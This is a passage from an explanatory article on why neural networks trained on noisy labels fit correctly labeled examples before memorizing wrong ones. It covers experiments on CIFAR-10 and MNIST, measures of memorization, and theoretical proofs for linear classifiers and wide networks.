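# Why neural networks learn clean patterns before they memorize wrong labels, and how far this protects them

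## What wrong labels, memorization and simplicity bias are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from training examples, each a picture with a label naming its class, and in most large collections some of the labels are wrong. Researchers often study this problem on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat, dog and truck. They deliberately corrupt some of the 50,000 training labels, leave the 10,000 test labels correct, and measure how well a neural network trained on the corrupted set classifies the test pictures.

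Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, using ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, with 40% of the training labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabeled pictures. Later it learned to reproduce the wrong labels. These are called the early-learning phase and the memorization phase. Nothing in the training data marks a label as false, so the network can learn the true class of a mislabeled picture of a cat only from the other cat pictures.

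A wrong label is a training label that differs from the true class of its example. Label noise means wrong labels in general, and the noise rate is the fraction of training examples with wrong labels. A clean example has a correct label.

### Where wrong labels come from

Labeling a large dataset carefully is slow and expensive, so dataset builders use cheaper methods. Some scrape pictures from the web and derive each label from the surrounding text. Others pay crowd workers, or let sensors or an existing model assign the labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, also attributes wrong labels to cases so difficult that experts get them wrong and to attackers who flip labels deliberately. It puts the reported share of wrong labels in real datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%.

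Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured how often crowd workers mislabel CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of everyday things. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled each training picture. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three reduced the error rate to 9.03%. The researchers also built a "worst" set, which keeps a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. Labels scraped from the web can be about as noisy without anyone selecting the mistakes. An estimated 38% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a collection of about a million clothing pictures.

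Some "wrong" labels are defensible. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, includes pictures of a man holding a flatfish. Workers tended to label these "man", which counts as an error because the official class is "flatfish".

### Symmetric, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Two datasets with the same noise rate can contain very different errors. A transition matrix describes the errors by class. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example whose true class is $i$ is labeled $j$, so each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that examples of each class are labeled correctly. The numbers below are an invented example with three classes.

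| True class | Symmetric: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | Class-dependent: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The left half shows symmetric noise, in which each wrong label is drawn uniformly at random from the other classes. With noise rate $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes, the diagonal entries are $1-\varepsilon$ and all others are $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The right half shows class-dependent noise (many papers call it asymmetric), where the probabilities depend on the true class. In this example, cats and dogs are often mislabeled as each other, while trucks are rarely mislabeled. If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate on the right is 28%.

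Quoted rates for symmetric noise are not always comparable, because experimenters draw the random labels in different ways. Some draw only from the other classes. Others draw from all the classes, including the true one, so with ten classes a nominal corruption of 40% leaves only 36% of the labels wrong.

In instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the individual picture as well as its class, as when people mislabel a blurred or ambiguous photograph but get the sharp ones right. Human labeling errors are of this kind. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, people confused trucks and automobiles with each other in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs. A class-dependent matrix could still capture that pattern. To test whether errors also depended on the picture, Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures of each true class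 into five groups of similar appearance and estimated the labeling errors in each group. The errors differed between groups, but they hardly differed in artificial noise generated from the same average matrix. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a discrepancy arising by chance was around $10^{-36}$.

### How a label acts on the network

For each picture the network computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

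$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labeled class. If the label is "cat", the loss is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.41. If someone has mislabeled the picture "dog", the same output has a loss of about 1.41, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and the label, not on what the picture shows.

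Training lowers the average loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which each weight (each adjustable number in the network) should change to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. "Stochastic" refers to the random batches. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and training usually lasts for many epochs.

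How hard one example pulls on the weights depends on its residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the labeled class and 0 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues write the gradient of the loss over $n$ examples as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(p_i - y_i)$$

where $p_i - y_i$ is the residual of example $i$, and $J_i$ records how each weight affects each class score for that picture. The label appears only in the residual. For the cat above, the label "cat" gives the residual (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, the negative entry raises the cat score and the positive entries lower the other two. The label "dog" gives (0.67, −0.76, 0.09), so the same picture now pushes the cat score down and the dog score up, and with about twice the force. An example stops pulling when the network gives its label a probability close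 to 1, whether the label is true or false.

### Memorized and retained fractions

When the network is run on a training picture with a wrong label, it can predict the true class, the wrong label it was given in training, or some other class. The retained fraction is the share of mislabeled training examples for which it predicts the true class, and the memorized fraction is the share for which it predicts the wrong label. The two need not add up to 1, because the network may predict some other class. If 20,000 pictures have wrong labels and the network predicts the true class for 14,000 of them and the wrong label for 2,000, the retained fraction is 70% and the memorized fraction is 10%. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the retained fraction rose first, and the memorized fraction overtook it later.

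Computing either number requires knowing the true classes. Nobody has checked the labels of most web-scraped pictures, which is a large part of why research relies on clean datasets whose labels were deliberately corrupted.

"Memorization" has other definitions. In the survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) find the existing definitions inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. The one they regard as most general, from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, is the probability that the trained network gives an example its label, minus the same probability when that example is left out of the training set. For symmetric noise, this should mostly agree with the memorized fraction, because a network that never trained on a picture of a ship labeled "frog" is unlikely to call it a frog. The two measures can differ when the errors are systematic. A cat that looks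 like a dog and is labeled "dog" may be classified as a dog whether or not it was in the training set. Feldman's measure would then be low, but the memorized fraction would still count the example.

### Networks can fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with the usual settings. A version of Inception, an image network, with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but it scored 85.75% on the test set. Neither run used any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

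The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures and 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there. Networks could even fit labels attached to random pixels. Training on random labels took longer than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can represent any labeling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 pictures, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network trained on those pictures.

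Classical learning theory could not explain this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the older reasoning. Training error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, and true risk is its probability of getting a fresh example wrong. If a learning method can return only a limited range of functions, then with enough data the two are close for all those functions at once, so a low training error is good evidence of a low true risk. For a network that can fit any labels, this guarantee gives no useful bound on true risk. The network's size and design also cannot explain the difference between 85.75% and 9.78%, since they were identical in both runs.

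Zhang and colleagues corrupted varying shares of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, errors included. Test error rose steadily with the amount of corruption and reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only when the labels were completely random. If the networks had merely stored the labels, test accuracy should have fallen to chance as soon as they could store them all. The same happened with the human labels. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with plain cross-entropy on the "worst" set, and it got 77.69% of the test pictures right even though only 59.79% of its training labels were correct.

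### Simplicity bias

The most common explanation for why networks learn clean patterns first is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions of the input before complex ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize. Part of the preference for simple functions may exist before training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) traces it to the network's design, particularly its activation functions, and argues that gradient descent can reinforce it.

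What counts as simple is less settled. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) called the notion vague, and for their own test data they defined it by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues go further and argue that no theorem yet connects the simplicity of an individual fitted function to its accuracy on new data, so calling a network's solution simple does not by itself explain why it generalizes.

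One way to make the idea of simplicity bias exact is to count bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models the network as a learner that seeks the shortest total description of its data, which is the length of the function plus the length of whatever is needed to recover the labels from the function's predictions. In CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a function that captures what cats look like has to be described only once, and it then helps predict the labels of 3,000 correctly labeled cats. But even for someone who knows the true class of every picture, the given labels hold about 2.2 further bits each, or roughly 112,000 bits in all, and nothing in the pictures can shorten that. A function that stores the wrong labels only moves those bits from the description of the labels to the description of the function, so an ideal compressor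 would gain nothing by memorizing them. Real networks memorize them anyway if they train long enough, so their bias at most affects what they learn first.

That is still enough to help when the training labels are noisy and the test labels are clean. Correct labels share a pattern that scattered errors lack, so a preference for simple functions steers the network toward the pattern the test measures. The same preference hurts when the simplest pattern is misleading, as when a classifier learns to recognize water birds by the water behind them.

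## Measurements of the order in which examples are fitted

Papers on noisy labels usually cite Arpit and colleagues for the claim that networks learn shared patterns before they memorize. Most of their experiments give only indirect evidence of this order, because they compare networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. Later researchers got more direct evidence by tracking mislabeled examples through training.

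Arpit and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 small grayscale training pictures of handwritten digits. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Theirs had two hidden layers of 4,096 units each and normally trained for 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across each picture, and halved the step size of SGD every 15 epochs.

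They made two kinds of noisy data from these sets. In one, they replaced the labels of some or all examples with random ones. In the other, they kept the labels and replaced the pictures with random pixel values that had the same mean and variance as the real ones. A network can fit completely random data only by memorizing it, so these versions served as a reference for what memorization looks like.

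### Easy and hard examples after one epoch

If a network simply memorized its training set, one example should be about as hard to fit as another. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained the perceptron 100 times for one epoch each, with new random starting weights and a new order of the examples each time. For each of 1,000 examples, they computed the share of the 100 networks that misclassified it. On real data, many examples were classified correctly by almost all of the networks or by almost none.

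On random pixels, the number of networks that fitted each example varied only as much as chance would produce. If each of the 100 networks had a 20% chance of fitting any one example, about 95% of the examples would be fitted by between 12 and 28 networks. The results for random pixels closely followed this kind of distribution. On real pictures with random labels, the number varied more than chance would produce but much less than on real data. Arpit and colleagues concluded that the networks still made some use of shared patterns in this case.

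So real data contain examples that a network learns almost immediately, whatever its starting weights. But none of these training sets mixed clean and wrong labels, so the experiment cannot show that networks fit wrong labels later. The real data also contained examples that nearly every network still got wrong after an epoch, so a late fit does not by itself mean that a label is wrong.

Two further comparisons by Arpit and colleagues support this. They computed how strongly the loss, after a number of SGD steps, depended on each example used in an earlier step. Only some examples had a large influence on real data, while nearly all did on random data. This test used a network with two layers of 16 units and only 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits. They also found that, as the training set grows, the number of epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy rises much more steeply for noise than for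 real data. When examples share a pattern, an additional one mostly repeats what the network has already learned, but the network has to memorize each additional random example.

### The critical sample ratio

To follow the learned function over time, Arpit and colleagues needed a measure of how complicated it was. They used the critical sample ratio. A picture $x$ is critical if some nearly identical picture $\hat{x}$ gets a different predicted class:

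$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) \neq \arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x-\hat{x}\|_\infty \le r$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's output for class $i$, and the condition on the right means that no pixel changes by more than $r$. They set $r$ to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to see. The critical sample ratio is the share of critical pictures in a set, and its definition doesn't use the labels. A high ratio means that the boundaries between predicted classes run close to many of the pictures, as they must if the function has small separate regions for individual examples.

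Nobody can check every nearby picture, so the researchers searched for one that changes the predicted class. The search starts at $x$ and computes how each pixel affects a class score. It moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of that effect, adds a small random nudge, and then limits each pixel to within $r$ of its starting value. If the predicted class has changed, $x$ is critical. Otherwise the search takes another step, up to a set limit. The random nudges help it leave points where the gradient is zero. The search can miss nearby pictures that would change the class, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

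They measured the ratio on validation pictures, which they kept out of training. On the training set, the ratio first rises and then falls, because training keeps pushing the pictures away from the class boundaries even after the network classifies them correctly.

The critical sample ratio on validation data rose gradually and then leveled off on real data, random pixels and random labels, and it was higher on the two kinds of noise. Because the ratio also rises when every label is correct, a rise alone is not a sign of memorization. When Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell while the critical sample ratio climbed steeply. The networks performed best while the functions they had learned were still fairly simple, and those functions became more complicated as the networks fit the noise.

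This evidence of the order is still indirect. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and training accuracy is 60%. The network may have fitted all the clean examples and none of the mislabeled ones, or 60% of each group. A peak in the validation curve makes the first possibility more plausible, but the curve measures performance on other pictures, so it doesn't show which training examples the network had fitted by then. The critical sample ratio has the same limitation.

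### Dropout slows memorization

Arpit and colleagues also tried to reduce memorization without impairing learning on real data. They used several regularizers, which are changes to training meant to reduce overfitting. At many strengths of each regularizer, they trained separate networks on real CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10 with random labels, then compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on real data. An ideal regularizer would lower the first accuracy without changing the second.

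Dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step, came closest to limiting memorization without impairing the learning of real patterns. Combining it with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on pictures altered to change its predictions, worked better still. Other regularizers, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), did this less well. Memorizing random labels and learning real patterns therefore respond differently to the same intervention, which suggests that the network does them in different ways. Arpit and colleagues claim only that dropout controls the speed of memorization. A network with dropout may still memorize if it trains for longer.

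### Following the mislabeled examples

Scoring clean and mislabeled examples separately shows which of them a network has fitted, which a single training accuracy does not. Liu and colleagues did this for their ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. They plotted the share of clean examples that the network classified correctly, and the shares of mislabeled examples that it assigned to their true class, their wrong label or a third class.

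The network learned the clean examples early, and their residuals then shrank toward zero. The fraction of wrong labels it memorized rose only later. Liu and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier can go through an early-learning phase and then a memorization phase, so the pattern does not depend on a deep network.

The curves come from one architecture at one noise rate. Liu and colleagues drew replacement labels from all ten classes, so only about 36% of the labels were wrong. When training on CIFAR-10, they also cut the step size by a factor of 100 after 40 epochs and again after 80. The epoch at which the network moves from learning clean patterns to memorizing wrong labels depends on that schedule and does not carry over to other networks.

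### Timing at different noise rates

The most detailed timing measurements come from Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST for 200 epochs, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They drew each wrong label uniformly from the nine incorrect classes, so the stated noise rates are exact. They repeated every condition with ten random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

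| Noise rate | Retained fraction at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when memorized fraction reaches 10% | Epoch when it reaches 50% | Epoch when it reaches 90% | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
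| 80% | 0.828 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At a noise rate of 40%, 24,000 of the 60,000 training digits have a wrong label. After five epochs the network assigned about 23,000 of them to their true class, and it had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels at every noise rate. Its accuracy on the given labels at the four noise rates was 79.0%, 59.1%, 39.3% and 20.0%, almost exactly the share of clean labels in each training set. In these runs, a network with a training accuracy near 60% had fitted nearly all the clean examples and almost none of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 it had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

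Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, well before the memorized fraction reached 10% at epochs 10 to 12, so the peak does not mark when the network starts to output the wrong labels. One likely reason is that an example counts as memorized only when its wrong label becomes the top prediction, but that label affects the weights from the first step.

The network also passed through an intermediate stage between the two phases. At 80% noise, around epoch 16, it predicted neither the true class nor the wrong label for 36% of the mislabeled digits. That share fell to 3% by the end of training. A curve of the memorized fraction alone would not show this stage, in which the network no longer predicted the true class of many examples but had not yet memorized their wrong labels.

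### Checks on the memorized fraction

A network can match a wrong label by accident, without having memorized it. Baygorrea and Gomes estimated how often this happens from the network's predictions for all training examples of the same true class, mislabeled or not. If the network calls 20% of all 4s a 5, it will also match about 20% of the 4s that someone mislabeled as 5s. With $M$ for the memorized fraction and $M_{\text{chance}}$ for this accidental level, the corrected value is

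$$\kappa = \frac{M - M_{\text{chance}}}{1 - M_{\text{chance}}}$$

For symmetric noise up to 80%, the accidental level after one epoch was at most 2.1%, so the correction hardly matters. It matters a great deal for pair-flip noise, a simple form of class-dependent noise in which every wrong label is the next class in order. With 40% of the labels flipped this way, the memorized fraction was already 21.0% after one epoch, but the accidental level was 19.4%. The corrected value is $(0.210-0.194)/(1-0.194)$, or about 2%. The network had begun to classify some digits as the next digit, whether or not their own labels were wrong. The memorized fraction reached 10% at epoch 1.8 without the correction and at epoch 6.9 with it. Reporting only the raw fraction can therefore make memorization appear to start too early when the errors follow a pattern.

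Baygorrea and Gomes also tested whether the later rise came from storing individual labels. They computed how much a prediction reveals about the given label once the true class is known, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the training digits under symmetric noise, this measure reached 0.86 to 0.94 by epoch 200. When they drew new wrong labels for the test digits, which were not used in training, it stayed at about 0.03 or below. The network had stored the particular errors in its training set, not learned a rule that would predict new ones. Baygorrea and Gomes note that the measure adds little to what the accuracies on clean and mislabeled examples already imply.

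When every label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned from the wrong labels, because a digit labeled "3" was certainly not a 3. When Baygorrea and Gomes instead drew every label at random from all ten classes, the labels carried no information about the true class, and test accuracy was 10.1%.

Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the symmetric-noise runs with SGD, with other training settings, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. In all of these runs, test accuracy peaked earlier at higher noise rates. With SGD, a typical network fitted 99.9% of its training labels by epoch 18 when the labels were clean, but needed 113 to 122 epochs when some were wrong. None of the Adam runs in the table reached 99.9% within 200 epochs, but Adam did reach it at noise rates up to 60% when the step size shrank gradually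 during training.

These results come from one simple architecture, two small datasets and artificial noise. MNIST is also easy. The same perceptron gets 98.6% of the test digits right after training on clean labels, so a short early-learning phase is expected there. The epoch numbers do not transfer to larger networks or to labels scraped from the web.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

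Comparing several networks trained on the same data provides another kind of evidence. Networks that learn the same pattern should end up similar whatever their random starting weights. Networks that memorize can differ more, because a network can store arbitrary labels in many ways.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random labels, and then compared them. Two were copies of VGG11, an 11-layer image network, with different starting weights. The others were VGG13, which is somewhat larger, and ResNet32, which has a different design. Every network fitted 100% of its training set.

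The four networks agreed completely on the training pictures, whether the labels were true or random, so Gu and Tresp looked for differences on other pictures. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and searched its outputs for the pictures that one network most strongly assigned to a given class. They gave these pictures to a second network and measured the distance between the two networks' class probabilities, averaged over the ten classes. The distance was very small between networks trained on true labels, even when their architectures differed, but large between networks trained on random labels, even between the two copies of VGG11. Gu and Tresp interpret this as networks learning true labels in one way but memorizing random labels in many different ways.

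They also trained VGG11 from ten different starting points. With true labels the training curves nearly coincided, but with random labels they diverged. Training accuracy on random labels also hardly changed at first and then rose quickly, while training on true labels showed no such delay. When they randomized only part of the labels, the networks became less similar as the noise rate rose.

The similarity measure compares finished networks, so it supports the idea that learning and memorization are different processes but cannot show which comes first. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) compared networks throughout training in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*. They trained ten copies of DenseNet, another image network, on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. At each epoch they recorded, for every training example, how many of the ten networks predicted its given label. Earlier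 work on clean data had found that usually either all the networks or none of them predict an example's label, because networks learn the same examples at about the same time.

To track this over training, Shwartz and colleagues used an index of agreement:

$$\mathrm{BI} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

where $a$ is the share of training examples whose given label all the networks predict, and $b$ is the share whose given label none of them predicts. An idealized case shows how it should behave. If every network has learned the clean 80% of the examples and none of the wrong labels, the index is $\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2}$, or 1.34. If all the networks then memorized the same wrong labels at the same time, examples would pass straight from the "none" group to the "all" group, and the index would decline steadily to 1. If each network memorizes in its own order, many mislabeled examples are in neither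 group for a while. The index can then drop as low as $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, before it climbs back to 1.

In the experiment, the index rose while the networks learned most of the clean examples, then fell, and then partly recovered. The dip and recovery are consistent with each network memorizing in its own order. Shwartz and colleagues also found that the networks learned the same mislabeled example at different epochs. In their experiments, the index dropped whenever test accuracy dropped. When test accuracy did not fall, the two were no longer linked, so the index is a poor guide to progress in training that does not overfit.

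This evidence addresses the question more directly than the comparison of finished networks, because it shows agreement rising while the networks learn the clean examples and falling as they memorize the mislabeled ones. But it describes tendencies in large groups. Shwartz and colleagues point out that networks learn some mislabeled examples at the same time as clean ones, and some early, so we cannot tell whether an example's label is right from when a single network fits it.

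## Why the correctly labeled majority steers early training

Three theoretical analyses published between 2020 and 2025 explain in much the same way why networks fit clean examples first. Correct labels pull the weights in a common direction, and the wrong labels cancel only part of that pull because there are fewer of them. An example with 100 pictures illustrates most of the argument.

### Sixty correct labels against forty wrong ones

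Suppose a training set has 50 pictures of cats and 50 of dogs, and 20 of each have the wrong label. One feature separates the classes perfectly, with a positive value for every cat and a negative value of the same size for every dog. The network has a single weight for this feature. Raising the weight raises the score of the true class equally for all 100 pictures, so at any point in training the network gives the true class the same probability $p$ for every picture. The weight starts at zero, so $p$ starts at 0.5.

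The force of each picture's pull on the weight is the size of its residual, which is $1-p$ upward for a clean picture and $p$ downward for a mislabeled one. The net pull is

$$60\,(1-p) - 40\,p = 100\,(0.6-p)$$

| Probability of the true class, $p$ | Upward pull of 60 clean pictures | Downward pull of 40 mislabeled pictures | Net pull | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 20 | +10 | 0.693 |
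| 0.55 | 27 | 22 | +5 | 0.678 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.65 | 21 | 26 | −5 | 0.678 |

The weight stops changing when $p$ reaches 0.6. The true class is then the top prediction for all 100 pictures, including the 40 with wrong labels, so the retained fraction is 100% and the memorized fraction is zero. The network matches 60% of the labels it was given, almost exactly the share that Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron matched early in training at the same noise rate.

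The average loss has hardly fallen by this point. Each clean picture still has a residual of 0.4, and each mislabeled picture has one of 0.6. Any change to the shared weight that lowers the loss on the mislabeled pictures now raises the loss on the clean ones by at least as much. The network can shrink the remaining residuals only by using features of individual pictures, such as an odd shadow in one corner.

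Suppose every picture also has one such feature, with its own weight. Only that picture pulls on this weight, with a force of 0.5 at the start, while the net pull on the shared weight is 10. The shared weight starts out moving 20 times as fast. With $n$ examples and noise rate $\varepsilon$, the ratio is $n(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it grows with the training set. For 10,000 pictures with 40% wrong labels, it is 2,000. The network reproduces a wrong label only once the picture's own weight outweighs the shared one, and by then the shared weight has long since settled. In a real network, the delay also depends on how strongly the weights respond to shared and individual features, which the spectrum of the Jacobian (the matrix $J_i$ in the gradient formula) describes.

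### A proof for a linear classifier

The example has no randomness in its inputs, and a single feature identifies the class. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for data in which inputs from the same class differ much more than the two class centers do. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each class. The Gaussians are centered at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ has length 1, and each coordinate varies independently around its center with standard deviation $\sigma$.

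The two centers are 2 units apart, but a typical input lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from its own center, which is 10 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and there are $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions. Most of the difference between two inputs is therefore unrelated to their classes.

Liu and colleagues created wrong labels by giving each label a probability $\Delta$ of being replaced by a coin toss. Half of the replacements leave the label correct, so the noise rate $\varepsilon$ is $\Delta/2$. The classifier has one weight vector $\theta$ and predicts the class from the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. They trained it by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, from a random start and with a fixed step size $\eta$.

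The theorem holds under two conditions as $n$ and $d$ grow together:

- The spread $\sigma$ must be below a constant that depends only on the noise rate.
- The number of dimensions must lie between $(1-\varepsilon)\,n$ and $n$.

With 10,000 examples and 25% wrong labels, the second condition allows 7,500 to 10,000 dimensions. The written proof covers noise rates up to 25%, and Liu and colleagues say it is straightforward to extend it to any rate safely below 50%.

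The theorem has three parts. The first two cover the steps before $T$, the first step at which $\theta \cdot v$ reaches 0.1. $T$ is at least on the order of $1/\eta$.

The first claim is that before step $T$, gradient descent moves in a direction whose correlation with $v$ is at least 1/6, while a random direction in so many dimensions would have almost none. The classifier initially assigns about half of the mislabeled examples to their true class, and by step $T$ it does so for more than 99.99% of them.

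The second claim is that the pull of the clean examples fades. Between the start of training and $T$, the average squared residual falls for the clean examples and rises for the mislabeled ones. The same happens in the worked example, where residuals go from 0.5 to 0.4 on clean pictures and from 0.5 to 0.6 on mislabeled ones.

The third claim is that memorization follows. As training continues without limit, the classifier comes to reproduce every label it was given.

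The proof uses a separate observation for each phase. At the start, $\theta$ has almost no component along $v$, so the residuals of all the examples are about the same size. The update is then close to a plain average of the inputs, with each input's sign set by its label. Along $v$, a clean example contributes $+1$ and a mislabeled one $-1$, so the average is $1-2\varepsilon$, or 0.5 at a noise rate of 25%. The differences between individual examples point in many directions and largely cancel.

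Once $\theta$ has a clear component along $v$, the gradient begins to point in directions perpendicular to $v$, along which individual examples differ. The lower limit on $d$ guarantees enough of these directions. When $d$ is above $(1-\varepsilon)\,n$, a flat boundary that reproduces all the given labels almost certainly exists. Gradient descent on this loss eventually finds such a boundary if one exists.

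The theorem shows that a model need not be deep to learn clean patterns before it memorizes wrong labels. It also limits what "simple" can mean if simplicity bias is the explanation. A linear classifier's boundary is always one flat surface, so if we count the boundary's straight pieces, as Shah and colleagues did, the classifier that ignores the wrong labels is exactly as simple as the one that has memorized them. In the proof, the clean pattern is learned first because more examples pull the weights in its direction.

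Liu and colleagues also simulated 50 points in 100 dimensions, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 40% of the labels flipped. The classifier first learned the true labels and later memorized the wrong ones. This simulation lies outside the theorem's conditions, because it has twice as many dimensions as points and the last step of the accuracy bound would need a $\sigma$ below about 0.005. So the behavior seems to occur beyond those conditions too, although a simulation with 50 points is limited evidence.

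For deep networks, Liu and colleagues offer an analogy in which the Jacobian $J_i$ replaces the input. They also measured the residuals of their ResNet-34 and found that those of the mislabeled examples dominated once those of the clean examples had shrunk. The theorem does not carry over to deep networks, because a network's Jacobian changes during training while a linear classifier's inputs stay the same. They name this gap between linear and nonlinear models as an open problem.

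### Opposing gradients within a class

In *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, Chaoyue Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) studied the gradients of single examples. (Sheng Liu, who led the 2020 paper, is a different researcher.) They use the term "clean-priority learning" for the tendency to fit clean examples first.

For two classes, the gradient formula for one example reduces to

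$$(f - y)\,\nabla h$$

where $f$ is the probability that the network gives to class 1, $y$ is the label (0 or 1), and $\nabla h$ is the Jacobian for this picture. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the factor in front is positive for one label and negative for the other. Changing a label therefore turns the gradient around by 180 degrees.

If similar pictures also have similar $\nabla h$, then a mislabeled cat pulls the weights in nearly the opposite direction from the correctly labeled cats. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin proved that this similarity carries over in two-layer networks of unlimited width. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ have gradients $\nabla h$ at an angle $\theta_h$, with

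$$\cos\theta_h = \frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}\cos\theta + \frac{1}{2\pi}\sin\theta$$

Gradients are about 37 degrees apart for inputs 30 degrees apart, and about 81 degrees apart for inputs 90 degrees apart. Before training, networks with up to five layers and 512 units per layer showed the same or a similar relation.

The researchers then computed the gradients of individual examples in an untrained network, using the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST with 30% of the labels flipped. Within each true class, the summed gradient of the mislabeled digits pointed almost exactly opposite to that of the clean digits. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so clean and mislabeled examples have gradients of about the same size. The clean sum is longer only because there are more clean examples. At a noise rate of $\varepsilon$, it is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as long as the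 mislabeled sum, or 1.5 times at a noise rate of 40%, the same ratio as the 30 to 20 in the table above.

To follow training beyond the first step, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume that the two sums stay exactly opposite for some time. At step $t$, the mislabeled examples of each class contribute $-\alpha_t$ times the gradient of the clean ones, with $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on the noisy data is then identical to gradient descent on the same data with every label corrected, except that the step size shrinks from $\eta$ to

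$$\eta_t' = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{1+\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

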